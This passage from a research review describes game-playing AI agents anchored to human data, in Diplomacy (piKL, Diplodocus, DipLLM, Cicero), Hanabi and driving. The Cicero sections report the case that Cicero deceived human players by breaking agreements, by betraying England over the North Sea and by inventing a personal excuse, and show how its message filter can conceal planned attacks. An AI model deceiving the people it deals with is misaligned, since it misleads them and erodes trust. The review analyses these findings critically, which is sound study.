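where T is the number of rounds, R is the player's regret and B is the largest possible difference between two rewards.

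The proof compares the agent with a player that uses the anchor in every round and therefore incurs no penalty. The agent's average result after penalties is at most R/T below that player's, by the definition of regret. Its average reward before penalties is at most B higher. Its average penalty therefore can't exceed B + R/T, or it would be more than R/T behind. Dividing by λ gives a limit of (B + R/T)/λ on its average divergence from the anchor. A mixture of policies never diverges more than the policies do on average, so the same limit holds for π̄.

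After many rounds, R/T is negligible. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so B = 1 and the limit is about 1/λ, which is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. These limits are very loose. An agent that always chose a move people make once in 22,000 times would diverge from human play by only 10 nats. In the example above, the actual divergence is 0.009 nats at λ = 0.1 and 3.25 nats at λ = 0.01, while the limits are 10 and 100 nats.

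Replacing B in the proof with the reward the agent actually gains over the anchor gives a much tighter limit. At λ = 0.1 the agent gains 0.0016, so its divergence can't exceed 0.016 nats. At λ = 0.01 it gains 0.057, which allows up to 5.7 nats. The agent therefore stays close to human play unless the estimated gain from departing from it is large.

Staying close to the anchor also doesn't guarantee that the agent plays like people, because the imitation policy may predict them badly in unusual positions. And the theorem doesn't limit how much an adversary can gain against the agent. Jacob and colleagues address that in a separate theorem for two-player zero-sum games.

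### More human-like, and sometimes stronger

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL at several anchor strengths to see whether the penalty weakens an agent. They measured how well piKL predicted orders in 226 human games and how well it scored over 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy.

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. This held for players of different skill levels. With a weaker anchor (λ = 0.001), piKL beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

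That advantage may depend on the opponents, since an agent that predicts human moves should do well against six copies of an imitation policy. So the researchers also ran games with all seven seats filled at random from a pool of eight agents. In these games, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best agent without an anchor and 7.9% for the imitation policy. The first two averages each have a standard error of 0.7 points, so piKL's lead over unanchored search is small and uncertain.

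In chess and Go, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method in AlphaZero, guided by a human imitation policy. This search already has an implicit KL penalty, though with the two policies in the opposite order. The table shows how often each program predicted the human's move with the best of the settings tested.

| Players | Imitation alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
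| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains in accuracy are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points, and the same approach won more than 85% of games against imitation alone. Search improved accuracy most for the stronger chess players, perhaps because they plan further ahead. In Diplomacy, piKL matched the imitation policy's accuracy but didn't clearly improve on it.

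### One anchor strength for others, another for oneself

In piKL, λ determines both how the agent plays and how it expects others to play. With a high λ, the agent predicts others' moves realistically but plays weakly. Lowering λ strengthens its play, but the agent then expects everyone else to abandon human habits too whenever that seems profitable.

Bakhtin and colleagues separate the two in DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of planning, the algorithm sets every player's anchor strength, λ, to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 with equal probability. Some simulated players therefore stay close to human habits, while others mostly pursue their own score. The agent chooses its real move with λ = 0.0001. The simulated opponents have no access to that value, so they respond to the agent as another member of the mixed population, much as real opponents would.

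If a neighbour faces the three-move choice, a single λ of 0.001 makes the betrayal almost certain. The mixture of four λ values gives the betrayal a probability of 74% and the usual move 23%, so the agent can prepare for an attack without ruling out cooperation.

On the first turn, the agent uses higher values. It draws the population's values from a range of 0.01 to about 0.32 and plays at 0.01 itself, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

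The table compares this with other approaches.

| Approach | Anchor strength assumed for others | Anchor strength for own play |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Not needed | Infinite |
| Equilibrium without human data | Zero | Zero |
| Best response to imitation | Infinite | Zero |
| piKL | One value | The same value |
| DiL-piKL | A range of values | Low |

DiL-piKL looks for high-scoring moves, which an imitation policy does not. It also assumes that other players follow human conventions to some extent, unlike an ordinary equilibrium agent, so it has a reason to follow those conventions too. A best response to imitation treats the imitation policy as a perfect model of people, so, like the 2017 negotiation bots, it can learn to exploit mistakes that people would rarely make. The simulated players in DiL-piKL are less likely to make terrible moves because they also try to score well.

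At λ = 0.0001, the penalty on the agent's own move is almost negligible. Human data influences its play mainly through its model of other players and the networks that propose moves and evaluate positions.

### Training Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained an agent through self-play with a method close to DORA's, except that it computes each turn's policies with DiL-piKL and keeps the same human anchor throughout. The position-evaluating network therefore learns what a position is worth among players who are fairly human and fairly strong. A network whose estimates factored in the imitation policy's blunders would misjudge positions that require accurate defence.

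The resulting agent, Diplodocus, has two versions. During training, players in Diplodocus-Low had an anchor strength of either 0.0001 or 0.1, and players in Diplodocus-High had either 0.01 or 0.1. Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training and still predicted human moves well, whereas DORA and DNVI got worse at predicting them.

The researchers first tested each agent in games where they filled the seats at random from that agent and a fixed pool of eight programs. Each score has a standard error of one percentage point.

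| Agent | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Fixed anchor throughout training | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Fixed anchor throughout training | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start, frozen proposals in self-play | 20% |
| BRBot | Trained as a best response to imitation | 18% |
| DNVI | Human start only | 15% |
| DORA | None in training | 13% |

The comparison is fairly informative because these six agents share the same network design. Starting from human play added only about 2 points to DORA's score, and freezing the proposals added another 5. The agents with a permanent anchor scored at least 8 points more than any of the others.

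However, the pool may have favoured Diplodocus. It was meant to represent a range of human-like agents, but five of its eight programs also ran DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus was playing mostly with agents that planned similarly. Diplodocus still needed to be tested with people.

### The tournament with people

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, recruited through Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. Each game had six people and one of four agents. The players knew that one participant was a program but not which one, so they had little chance to study or single out the agent. They had five minutes per turn. They received an hourly wage because paying for results might have encouraged them to collude.

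| Agent | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. The ranking covers all participants, human and agent, who played at least five games, and adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the starting country. The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. Including those who played fewer than five games, only two people had a higher average than Diplodocus, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game.

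Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to show conclusively that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 6. The claim that modelling a range of players works better than a best response to imitation therefore rests mainly on the games between programs.

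The evidence that Diplodocus plays well with ordinary people is much stronger. Its scores are about three standard errors above the 14.3% par, and Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. DORA's non-human conventions left it far behind agents with similar networks that had learned from human play, though it still did roughly as well as an average participant.

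Three expert players also reviewed 28 games each, seven from each agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version fit each description. Their opinions of Diplodocus-Low ranged from "exceptional" to "very weak", so these judgements are useful mainly as descriptions of how the agents played.

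The experts' comments on DORA fit the idea of mismatched conventions. One said it tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would do, for example by repeatedly expecting Russia not to attack. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. BRBot, by contrast, offered support to everyone, which one expert thought was no better than signalling to nobody.

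One expert liked Diplodocus-Low partly because its reasons for changing alliances were easy to predict, but added that this was "potentially exploitable". Human-like predictability makes an agent a good ally, but it could also help an adversary exploit that agent.

### Training a language model towards piKL

Planning with piKL requires many calculations on every turn. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to produce similar moves directly. They generated games with DipNet and used piKL, with DipNet as the anchor, to estimate the value of different actions. They then trained the model towards a policy that combines those values with the anchor's probabilities.

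The model reads a written description of the board and chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking its earlier orders into account. The researchers proved that these separate choices can reproduce piKL's distribution over complete actions. Against six DipNets, the finished model scored 29.4%, compared with 0.8% for a trained model that chose all its orders at once.

DipLLM averaged 23.0% against a range of other agents, ahead of Cicero's 20.8%. Meta built Cicero to negotiate in English as well as move, but here it played without messages. DipLLM used about 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, whose total Xu and colleagues estimated from its use of computing hardware. Neither agent used planning in this comparison. When Cicero could plan again, DipLLM still won more than a seventh of its games against six copies of Cicero.

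All the opponents in these tests were programs. The comparison of DipLLM's opening moves with piKL's measures how well the model learned its target, but not how well people could cooperate with it. Because DipLLM depends on DipNet and piKL for training data, any errors in their model of human play could also carry over to DipLLM.

In one game the researchers describe, DipLLM played England and used two armies to hold France's attention while its fleets attacked a weakly defended sea region. They call this deliberate misdirection, but a single game can't establish the model's reasons, just as the 2017 request for worthless books couldn't establish that agent's reasons.

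## Cicero: tying both words and moves to human data

Diplodocus and DipLLM played Diplomacy without exchanging messages with other players. In the full game, players negotiate privately in pairs before every turn, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Meta's Cicero plays the full game, so it needs moves that fit human conventions and English that fits those moves. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain how they tied both to human data.

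### One turn, step by step

Cicero plans in terms of intents. An intent is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. A turn goes as follows:

1. An imitation policy reads the board, the recent moves and Cicero's conversations, and predicts every player's move. These predictions are the anchor.
2. Cicero refines them with DiL-piKL, the version of piKL that mixes several anchor strengths. It does this separately for each other player, using only the conversation the two of them share, because players can't react to messages they haven't seen.
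3. Cicero chooses the move a with the highest u(a) + λ · ln τ(a). Here u(a) is its expected score against the others' predicted moves, τ(a) is the move's probability under the anchor, and λ is 0.003.
4. To complete the intent, Cicero lists moves that the recipient might plausibly make and that people might plausibly discuss. It picks the one that would help Cicero most.
5. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters drafts messages that fit the intent.
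6. Filters reject drafts that make no sense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and when time runs out it plays the moves it chose most recently. If it intends to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, it might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

The language model learned from human messages to follow intents, but those messages come with no record of what their writers planned. The researchers therefore trained another model to label each message with the moves it suggested. A player's actual moves would have been poor labels, because players lie and change their minds. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports that they trained the labelling model mostly on honest turns, dropping the 5% of turns most likely to be followed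 by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". On 194 test messages, the labels contained the right moves 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

A false promise of support was therefore usually labeled "support", whatever the player did afterwards. The language model learned to describe the moves in the label, and during play Cicero gives it the move it plans to make. Experts checked unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found that 93% were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the model worked without intents.

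### What self-play trained

Reward from self-play shaped Cicero's judgement of positions, but never its language model.

| Part of Cicero | Source of training | Tie to human play |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games | Imitation |
| Anchor policy, which reads messages | Human games with messages | Imitation |
| Estimates of what positions are worth | Self-play without messages | Penalty for leaving a fixed human anchor |
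| Quick predictions of moves, without reading messages | The same self-play | The same penalty |
| Choice of its own move | None, calculated each turn | Weak penalty (λ = 0.003) |

Bakhtin and colleagues say they left messages out of self-play because simulating all the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. They also cite the 2017 negotiation bots, whose language became unreadable through self-play. Cicero's language model is not trained on a reward, so it cannot develop a code with a copy of itself.

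Leaving out the messages created another problem, since many moves result from private deals. But those deals leave patterns in human games. When Germany supports a French attack, for example, France has often agreed to make that attack. The researchers therefore used an anchor that predicts all seven players' moves jointly, which preserves these patterns without simulating messages.

Brown and colleagues tested the resulting position estimates against six programs that coordinated their moves. An agent using the estimates scored 55%, compared with 47% for one whose estimates assumed that players act independently. Against programs that did act independently, the first agent scored 22% and the second 26%. The estimates seem to have captured something specific about coordination, since they did better only against the programs that coordinated.

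### Why an imitator is gullible

A policy that imitates people can be manipulated through the messages it reads. Meta's announcement of Cicero (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games, people usually write this after a real agreement, and the other player then usually leaves Paris. An imitation policy learns that the message predicts the move, so it may leave Paris without any agreement, even if this is a serious mistake.

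The agreement causes both the message and the move, but the imitation policy learns only that the two occur together. More human data of the same kind would strengthen that association. The policy fails despite imitating accurately, because an opponent can send the message without an agreement.

Brown and colleagues measured the effect in one position. The imitation policy, playing England, assigned a probability of about 94% to moving its army by sea to Norway. Russia, which wanted the army to go elsewhere, then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the policy now assigned a probability of 85% to moving the army to Belgium.

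### How planning weakens the link

According to the supplement, Cicero's planning eliminates this weakness. The supplement gives no figures for Cicero in the Norway position, but the rule for choosing a move shows how planning protects it. Suppose Russia's message leaves Cicero's anchor at 85% for Belgium and 15% for Norway. The penalty then favours Belgium by 0.003 · ln(0.85/0.15), or about 0.005. Cicero still goes to Norway if it estimates that Norway's value exceeds Belgium's by more than 0.005, on a scale where the average player scores 0.143. If the message moved the anchor to 99% and 1%, the threshold would still be only 0.014.

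The message can therefore affect which of several nearly equal moves Cicero chooses, but it can't easily cause a blunder. "Eliminates" is still too strong, because the protection depends on accurate estimates. Cicero also keeps only the 35 candidate moves with the highest probability under the anchor, so a sufficiently misleading message could remove a good move from that list.

Opponents can also lie about their own plans. Cicero considers whether a player would gain by breaking a promise, and has no separate lie detector. Suppose a neighbour promises to withdraw, and the anchor therefore gives an attack a probability of only 10%. Cicero's predictions combine six anchor strengths from 0.001 to 0.3. The predictions below ignore an adjustment for uncertain positions and assume that the estimated scores have settled.

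| Neighbour's gain from attacking | Predicted probability of attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 60% |

Bakhtin and colleagues show this flexibility in a position where Cicero, as France, has offered England a truce. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for a French withdrawal, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave. It then pulls back its fleet and starts moving its armies off the coast. If England instead asks it to vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero refuses, withdrawing the fleet but keeping its armies in place. Moving the armies in the first case would leave the French coast less well defended if England were lying.

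Brown and colleagues tested gullibility more broadly in simulated games. They placed one agent among six copies of another, ran 280 games per line-up, and in some games let the single agent send about four times as many messages.

| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, talking more | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
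| Cicero, talking more | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Sending more messages raised scores greatly against imitation agents but very little against copies of Cicero. The larger of the two gains against Cicero was 1.4 points, with a margin of error of 1.2. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so an imitation agent becomes friendlier when it receives more of them. The content of the messages hardly mattered, since Cicero did at least as well against imitation agents when it played without its intents (35.5%) or without its nonsense filters (35.8%).

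This is good evidence that planning makes an agent much less gullible. But the talkative agents sent ordinary messages and did not search for a lie that would work on Cicero, so this was not a test against an adversary.

### Filters against bad messages

One drawback of basing messages on real plans is that Cicero may tell a player which territory it is about to attack. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing "rock" before a round of rock-paper-scissors. Their value filter takes eight draft messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and estimates Cicero's score if it then makes its planned move. When the drafts differ enough, which the researchers expected to happen about 15% of the time, the filter removes the worst three and Cicero sends one of the others at random.

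Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter accepted with ones it rejected in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, which is better than chance but leaves many disagreements. The test did not measure how often damaging messages still got through. The filter is deliberately mild. It chooses at random among five of eight drafts, which can't make any message more than 1.6 times as likely as before, so it can do little to pull Cicero's language away from human usage.

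A second filter removes messages that contradict the intent. In 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, annotators found 20 contradictions. The filter caught 65% of them but also rejected 24% of the other messages. The researchers set its threshold on these same messages, so it may catch a smaller share of contradictions in new games. A third filter, made up of 16 classifiers that detect nonsense, rejected 53% of drafts in live games.

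Some contradictions still reached players. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to that same move.

### Forty league games

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The top player averaged 35% over 11 games.

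Cicero took 25.8% of the points in seven-player games, so the other six players must have averaged 12.4%. The claim that Cicero scored more than twice the human average is therefore correct, but it follows from the 25.8% and isn't additional evidence. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes pass as human, and they expect longer formats to be harder. Players could not see one another's usernames, and no one told them which games included a program. The researchers hid the agent because players in earlier experiments had tried to identify it in order to attack it. Hiding it made the games a fairer test of play with ordinary counterparts, but also left opponents little chance to study Cicero and exploit what they learned.

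The league results also can't show how much of Cicero's performance came from its language and how much from its moves, because no silent version played in the same league.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. The design supports a narrow version of this claim, because Cicero bases each message on the move it currently plans to make. It can change that plan minutes later without telling anyone. For later turns, it bases messages on moves predicted by an imitation model, so a promise about next year doesn't come from a plan.

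In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue that Cicero was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which doesn't require a program to have beliefs or intentions. Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

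In one case, Cicero agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The designers can reasonably answer that a plan behind a broken agreement can be real when Cicero announces it and change afterwards. This answer is weaker for the North Sea, because Cicero made its agreement with Germany before its promise to England. Park and colleagues conclude that Cicero never intended to keep that promise. The order of the messages doesn't prove this, because the promise could have concerned a later turn or followed a temporary change of plan. Only the intent behind the promise would settle the matter. But England was misled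 either way, which is what counts under Park and colleagues' definition of deception.

The girlfriend story is false, but probably not a calculated lie. Brown and colleagues list invented personal details among the language model's known faults, and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such errors. People in the training data mention phone calls and partners, so a model trained to imitate them does too.

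Park and colleagues also treat training on a "truthful" subset as a failed attempt to make Cicero honest. But that subset trained the model that labelled messages with intents, while the language model learned from human messages in general, including lies. Their case would be stronger if it relied on the value filter, which rejects messages according to how the recipient would respond. The filter can stop Cicero from revealing an attack and leave the victim with a false sense of safety, even if every message Cicero sends is true.

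Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's designers, as claiming that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. That claim is much harder to defend than the one in the paper. Once Cicero has made a promise, the anchor gives a high probability to keeping it, because people usually do. But at λ = 0.003, a 99-to-1 preference for keeping the promise is worth only 0.014 points, so Cicero will break it for any larger estimated gain. The weak penalty that stops opponents from talking Cicero out of Paris also makes Cicero's promises unreliable.

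Selected transcripts can show that Cicero misled people, but not whether it did so more often than human players do.

### Strategy and persuasion in 24 later games

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. The players came from Diplomacy forums, received at least $70 per game and knew they would face a program. Before each round of talks, players entered their planned moves, and they marked whether each message they sent or received was a lie.

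A program then extracted the moves mentioned in messages and compared them with the moves players had planned and the moves they finally made. It counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move but didn't make it, and a successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move they hadn't originally planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
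|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By this count, Cicero broke its word less often than people did, but this supports the designers only weakly. About half of the commitments that the program flagged as broken were false alarms. The program also couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance or a deception built up over a long conversation, which are the kinds of deception that Park and colleagues describe.

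The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions are poor evidence, however, because they correctly identified only five lies among the messages between people. They could also usually tell which players were programs by the end of a game, and may have distrusted Cicero for that reason.

People lied to Cicero more often than to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but both are shares of all the messages people sent, most of which went to Cicero. About 5.3% of the messages people sent to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2.0% of the messages they sent to one another.

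Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But Ciceros held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. They may also have cooperated unusually well with each other. The result still points to strong play, and with each of the seven countries, Ciceros finished with more supply centres on average than people did.

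Cicero was much less impressive at persuading people. Its suggestions changed people's moves about half as often as other people's suggestions did. This may understate its ability, because people who know they are talking to a program may resist it. But Cicero also seemed weaker than people in the league games, where players didn't know they were playing a program. Brown and colleagues counted 2.6 supported attacks per game that Cicero successfully coordinated with another player, compared with 3.5 for the human players. The moves Cicero planned before any talk on a turn would have produced 2.1, so the conversations helped, but not enough to match people.

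Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Limiting the messages to game moves gave the best result, but it gained only 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more. They conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and gets little from communication. In the supplement's simulations, a Cicero that neither sent messages nor took them into account scored 10.5% against six ordinary Ciceros, well below an equal share of 14.3%, which suggests that communication helps somewhat more.

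## Do ordinary human partners require human data?

In Diplomacy, agents tied to human data did much better with people than DORA, which had none. The reasoning behind such ties applies to any task with several workable conventions, and it has four premises:

1. Many conventions would work, but people follow only a few of them.
2. Self-play usually settles on others.
3. Records of human behaviour show which ones people follow.
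4. An agent that stays close to those conventions gets better results with people.

If all four are true, human data helps. It is required only if an agent can't find the human conventions some other way, such as through a carefully designed reward or more varied training partners. Researchers have tested parts of this argument in the card game Hanabi and in simulated driving.

### What search does to human play in Hanabi

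Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website Board Game Arena, then added search. Before each move, the search simulates the rest of the game for every possible action, assuming the partner follows the imitation policy. The anchor strengths are larger than in Diplomacy because the maximum score is 25 in Hanabi and 1 in Diplomacy.

| Anchor strength λ | Human moves predicted | Score when one player searches | Score when both search |
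|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| Infinite (imitation only) | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

Without an anchor, search matched only a quarter of human moves, even though its simulations used a policy trained on human games. This fits the second premise, although some of the other moves may have been equally good and understandable to a person.

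The scores suggest that an anchor helps by making the players' assumptions about each other more accurate. At λ = 0, adding a second searcher lowers the score by almost three points because each player wrongly assumes that the other follows the imitation policy. At λ = 0.5, that assumption is close enough to the truth that adding a second searcher raises the score. However, all the partners here were programs.

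### Hanabi with strangers and experts

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested two agents with people. One was an ordinary best response to an imitation policy, like BRBot in Diplomacy. The other, piKL3, used the human data in three steps. First, the researchers trained a new model of human play on 250,000 games generated by piKL, varying the anchor strength to represent players of different skill. Second, they trained a best response to that model, with a penalty for leaving the original imitation policy. Third, during real games, piKL search with a strong anchor corrected severe mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

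In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The partners came in random order under random usernames, and nobody could chat. A team that made three errors scored zero.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
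| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

The margins are one standard error, and the first row includes two newcomers. Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed human experts as a partner for strangers. Its 2.6-point lead over the experts is weak evidence for this, because it is about 1.4 standard errors if the games are treated as independent. The two agents scored almost the same.

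The experts themselves averaged 23.1 points with one another but only 9.1 with beginners, so being human was not enough to make them good partners for other humans. Hu and colleagues think that advanced players have converged on a few well-known sets of conventions, which beginners presumably don't know.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the ordinary best response, and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games. The reported p-values, 0.097 and 0.058, correspond to one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so piKL3's advantage is uncertain here too.

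Neither experiment shows whether an agent needs human data, because both agents used it. Hu and colleagues left out agents trained without human data because these score around 16 points with a similar imitation policy, while their own two score around 23. That comparison favours their agents, which had trained with partners modelled on players from the same website. Scores with the imitation policy are also a poor predictor of scores with real people, since the ordinary best response scored 23.2 with the policy but only 16.7 with the 56 volunteers.

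### Half an hour of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied a similar penalty to simulated cars. They trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained agents by self-play with a reward for reaching a destination and a small penalty for deviating from the imitation policy. The penalty measured divergence from human to agent, the opposite direction from piKL's, so it mainly discouraged the agents from abandoning actions that people take.

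The researchers tested each agent in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, once among copies of itself and once among recordings of real traffic.

| Agent | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Destinations reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

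When recorded drivers replaced the copies, the collision rate rose by 18 points for ordinary self-play agents and by 8 points for penalised agents. Both kinds of agent had done fairly well among copies, so most of the difference seems to come from how they handled unfamiliar partners.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) later used far more self-play, about 63 years of simulated driving. They also added a direct penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The table shows their results among recorded drivers.

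| Human data | All collisions | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road | Drives completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Even with no human data, the collision rate was now a tenth of the rate in the 2024 study. The two studies used different simulators and rewards, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but better training without human examples evidently removed most of the crashes. Adding thirty minutes of human data then reduced the collisions the agent caused by two thirds, but it also made the agent leave the road more often, and the share of safe drives hardly changed.

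The remaining crashes were much milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the change in speed at impact and considered the risk of serious injury substantially higher when it exceeded 15 mph. By their percentages, about 50 of the 213 crashes caused by the agent without human data exceeded 15 mph, compared with about one of the 62 caused by the agent with human data.

### Recorded drivers do not react

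In both studies, the other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the agent did. Neither study put the agents on the road with people, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that only real driving can fully test compatibility with human drivers.

Recorded traffic also gives human-like agents an advantage. The original driver normally got through the scene without a crash, so a car that copies that driver's path and timing will avoid the other cars without coordinating with them. A car that arrives early may hit a recorded car whose driver would have braked in real life. In the 2026 study, agents without human data finished their drives in an average of 38 steps (3.8 seconds), compared with 64 steps (6.4 seconds) for agents with it. Part of the benefit of human data may therefore come from driving at the recorded speed.

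Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a stronger anchor, a large model of human traffic that takes the whole scene as input. They scored realism by how closely simulated traffic matched recordings. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, the anchored agents 0.741 and the traffic model 0.766. Agents anchored to a small traffic model that scored only 0.636 still reached 0.732, so a rough model of human driving may be enough.

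Their tests also show why the penalty works better than a simple reward for likely human actions. The KL divergence has two parts:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln π(a) − Σ π(a) · ln τ(a).

Minimising the first part favours variety, and minimising the second favours actions that people often take. If 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right, an agent that minimises only the second part always goes left. An agent that minimises the whole divergence copies the 60–40 split. In one comparison, adding a reward for likely human actions changed realism from 0.70 to 0.69, while adding the KL penalty raised it to 0.73.

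Again, no people took part. The anchor and the realism score both came from the same traffic recordings, so tying an agent to that anchor should almost automatically improve its score. Chang and colleagues themselves criticise the score. In one scene, their agent scored poorly for driving straight on because the recorded driver had turned into a car park, even though driving straight on was perfectly acceptable.

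### Driving without human examples

The main evidence against the need for human data comes from Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They trained an agent on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in a system called Gigaflow, with no recordings of human drivers. They report that the agent achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, did better than earlier systems in recorded real-world traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

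That last figure amounts to more than 3 million km. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a rate for American drivers of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. But the agent's figure comes from self-play, where the other cars used the same policy, so it is not evidence of safety among people. The results in recorded traffic are more relevant, though the recorded drivers could not react to the agent.

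Gigaflow also relied on human knowledge, though not on human examples. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe similar terms in their own version, including rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane and facing along the road, and a penalty for crossing a red light. The map also fixes the legal direction of each lane. The designers therefore specified many of the conventions that an imitation policy would have learned from drivers.

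Sisask and colleagues trained their agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. On three sets of test routes, the agents scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were not trained on the test maps, so the gap is weak evidence about self-play.

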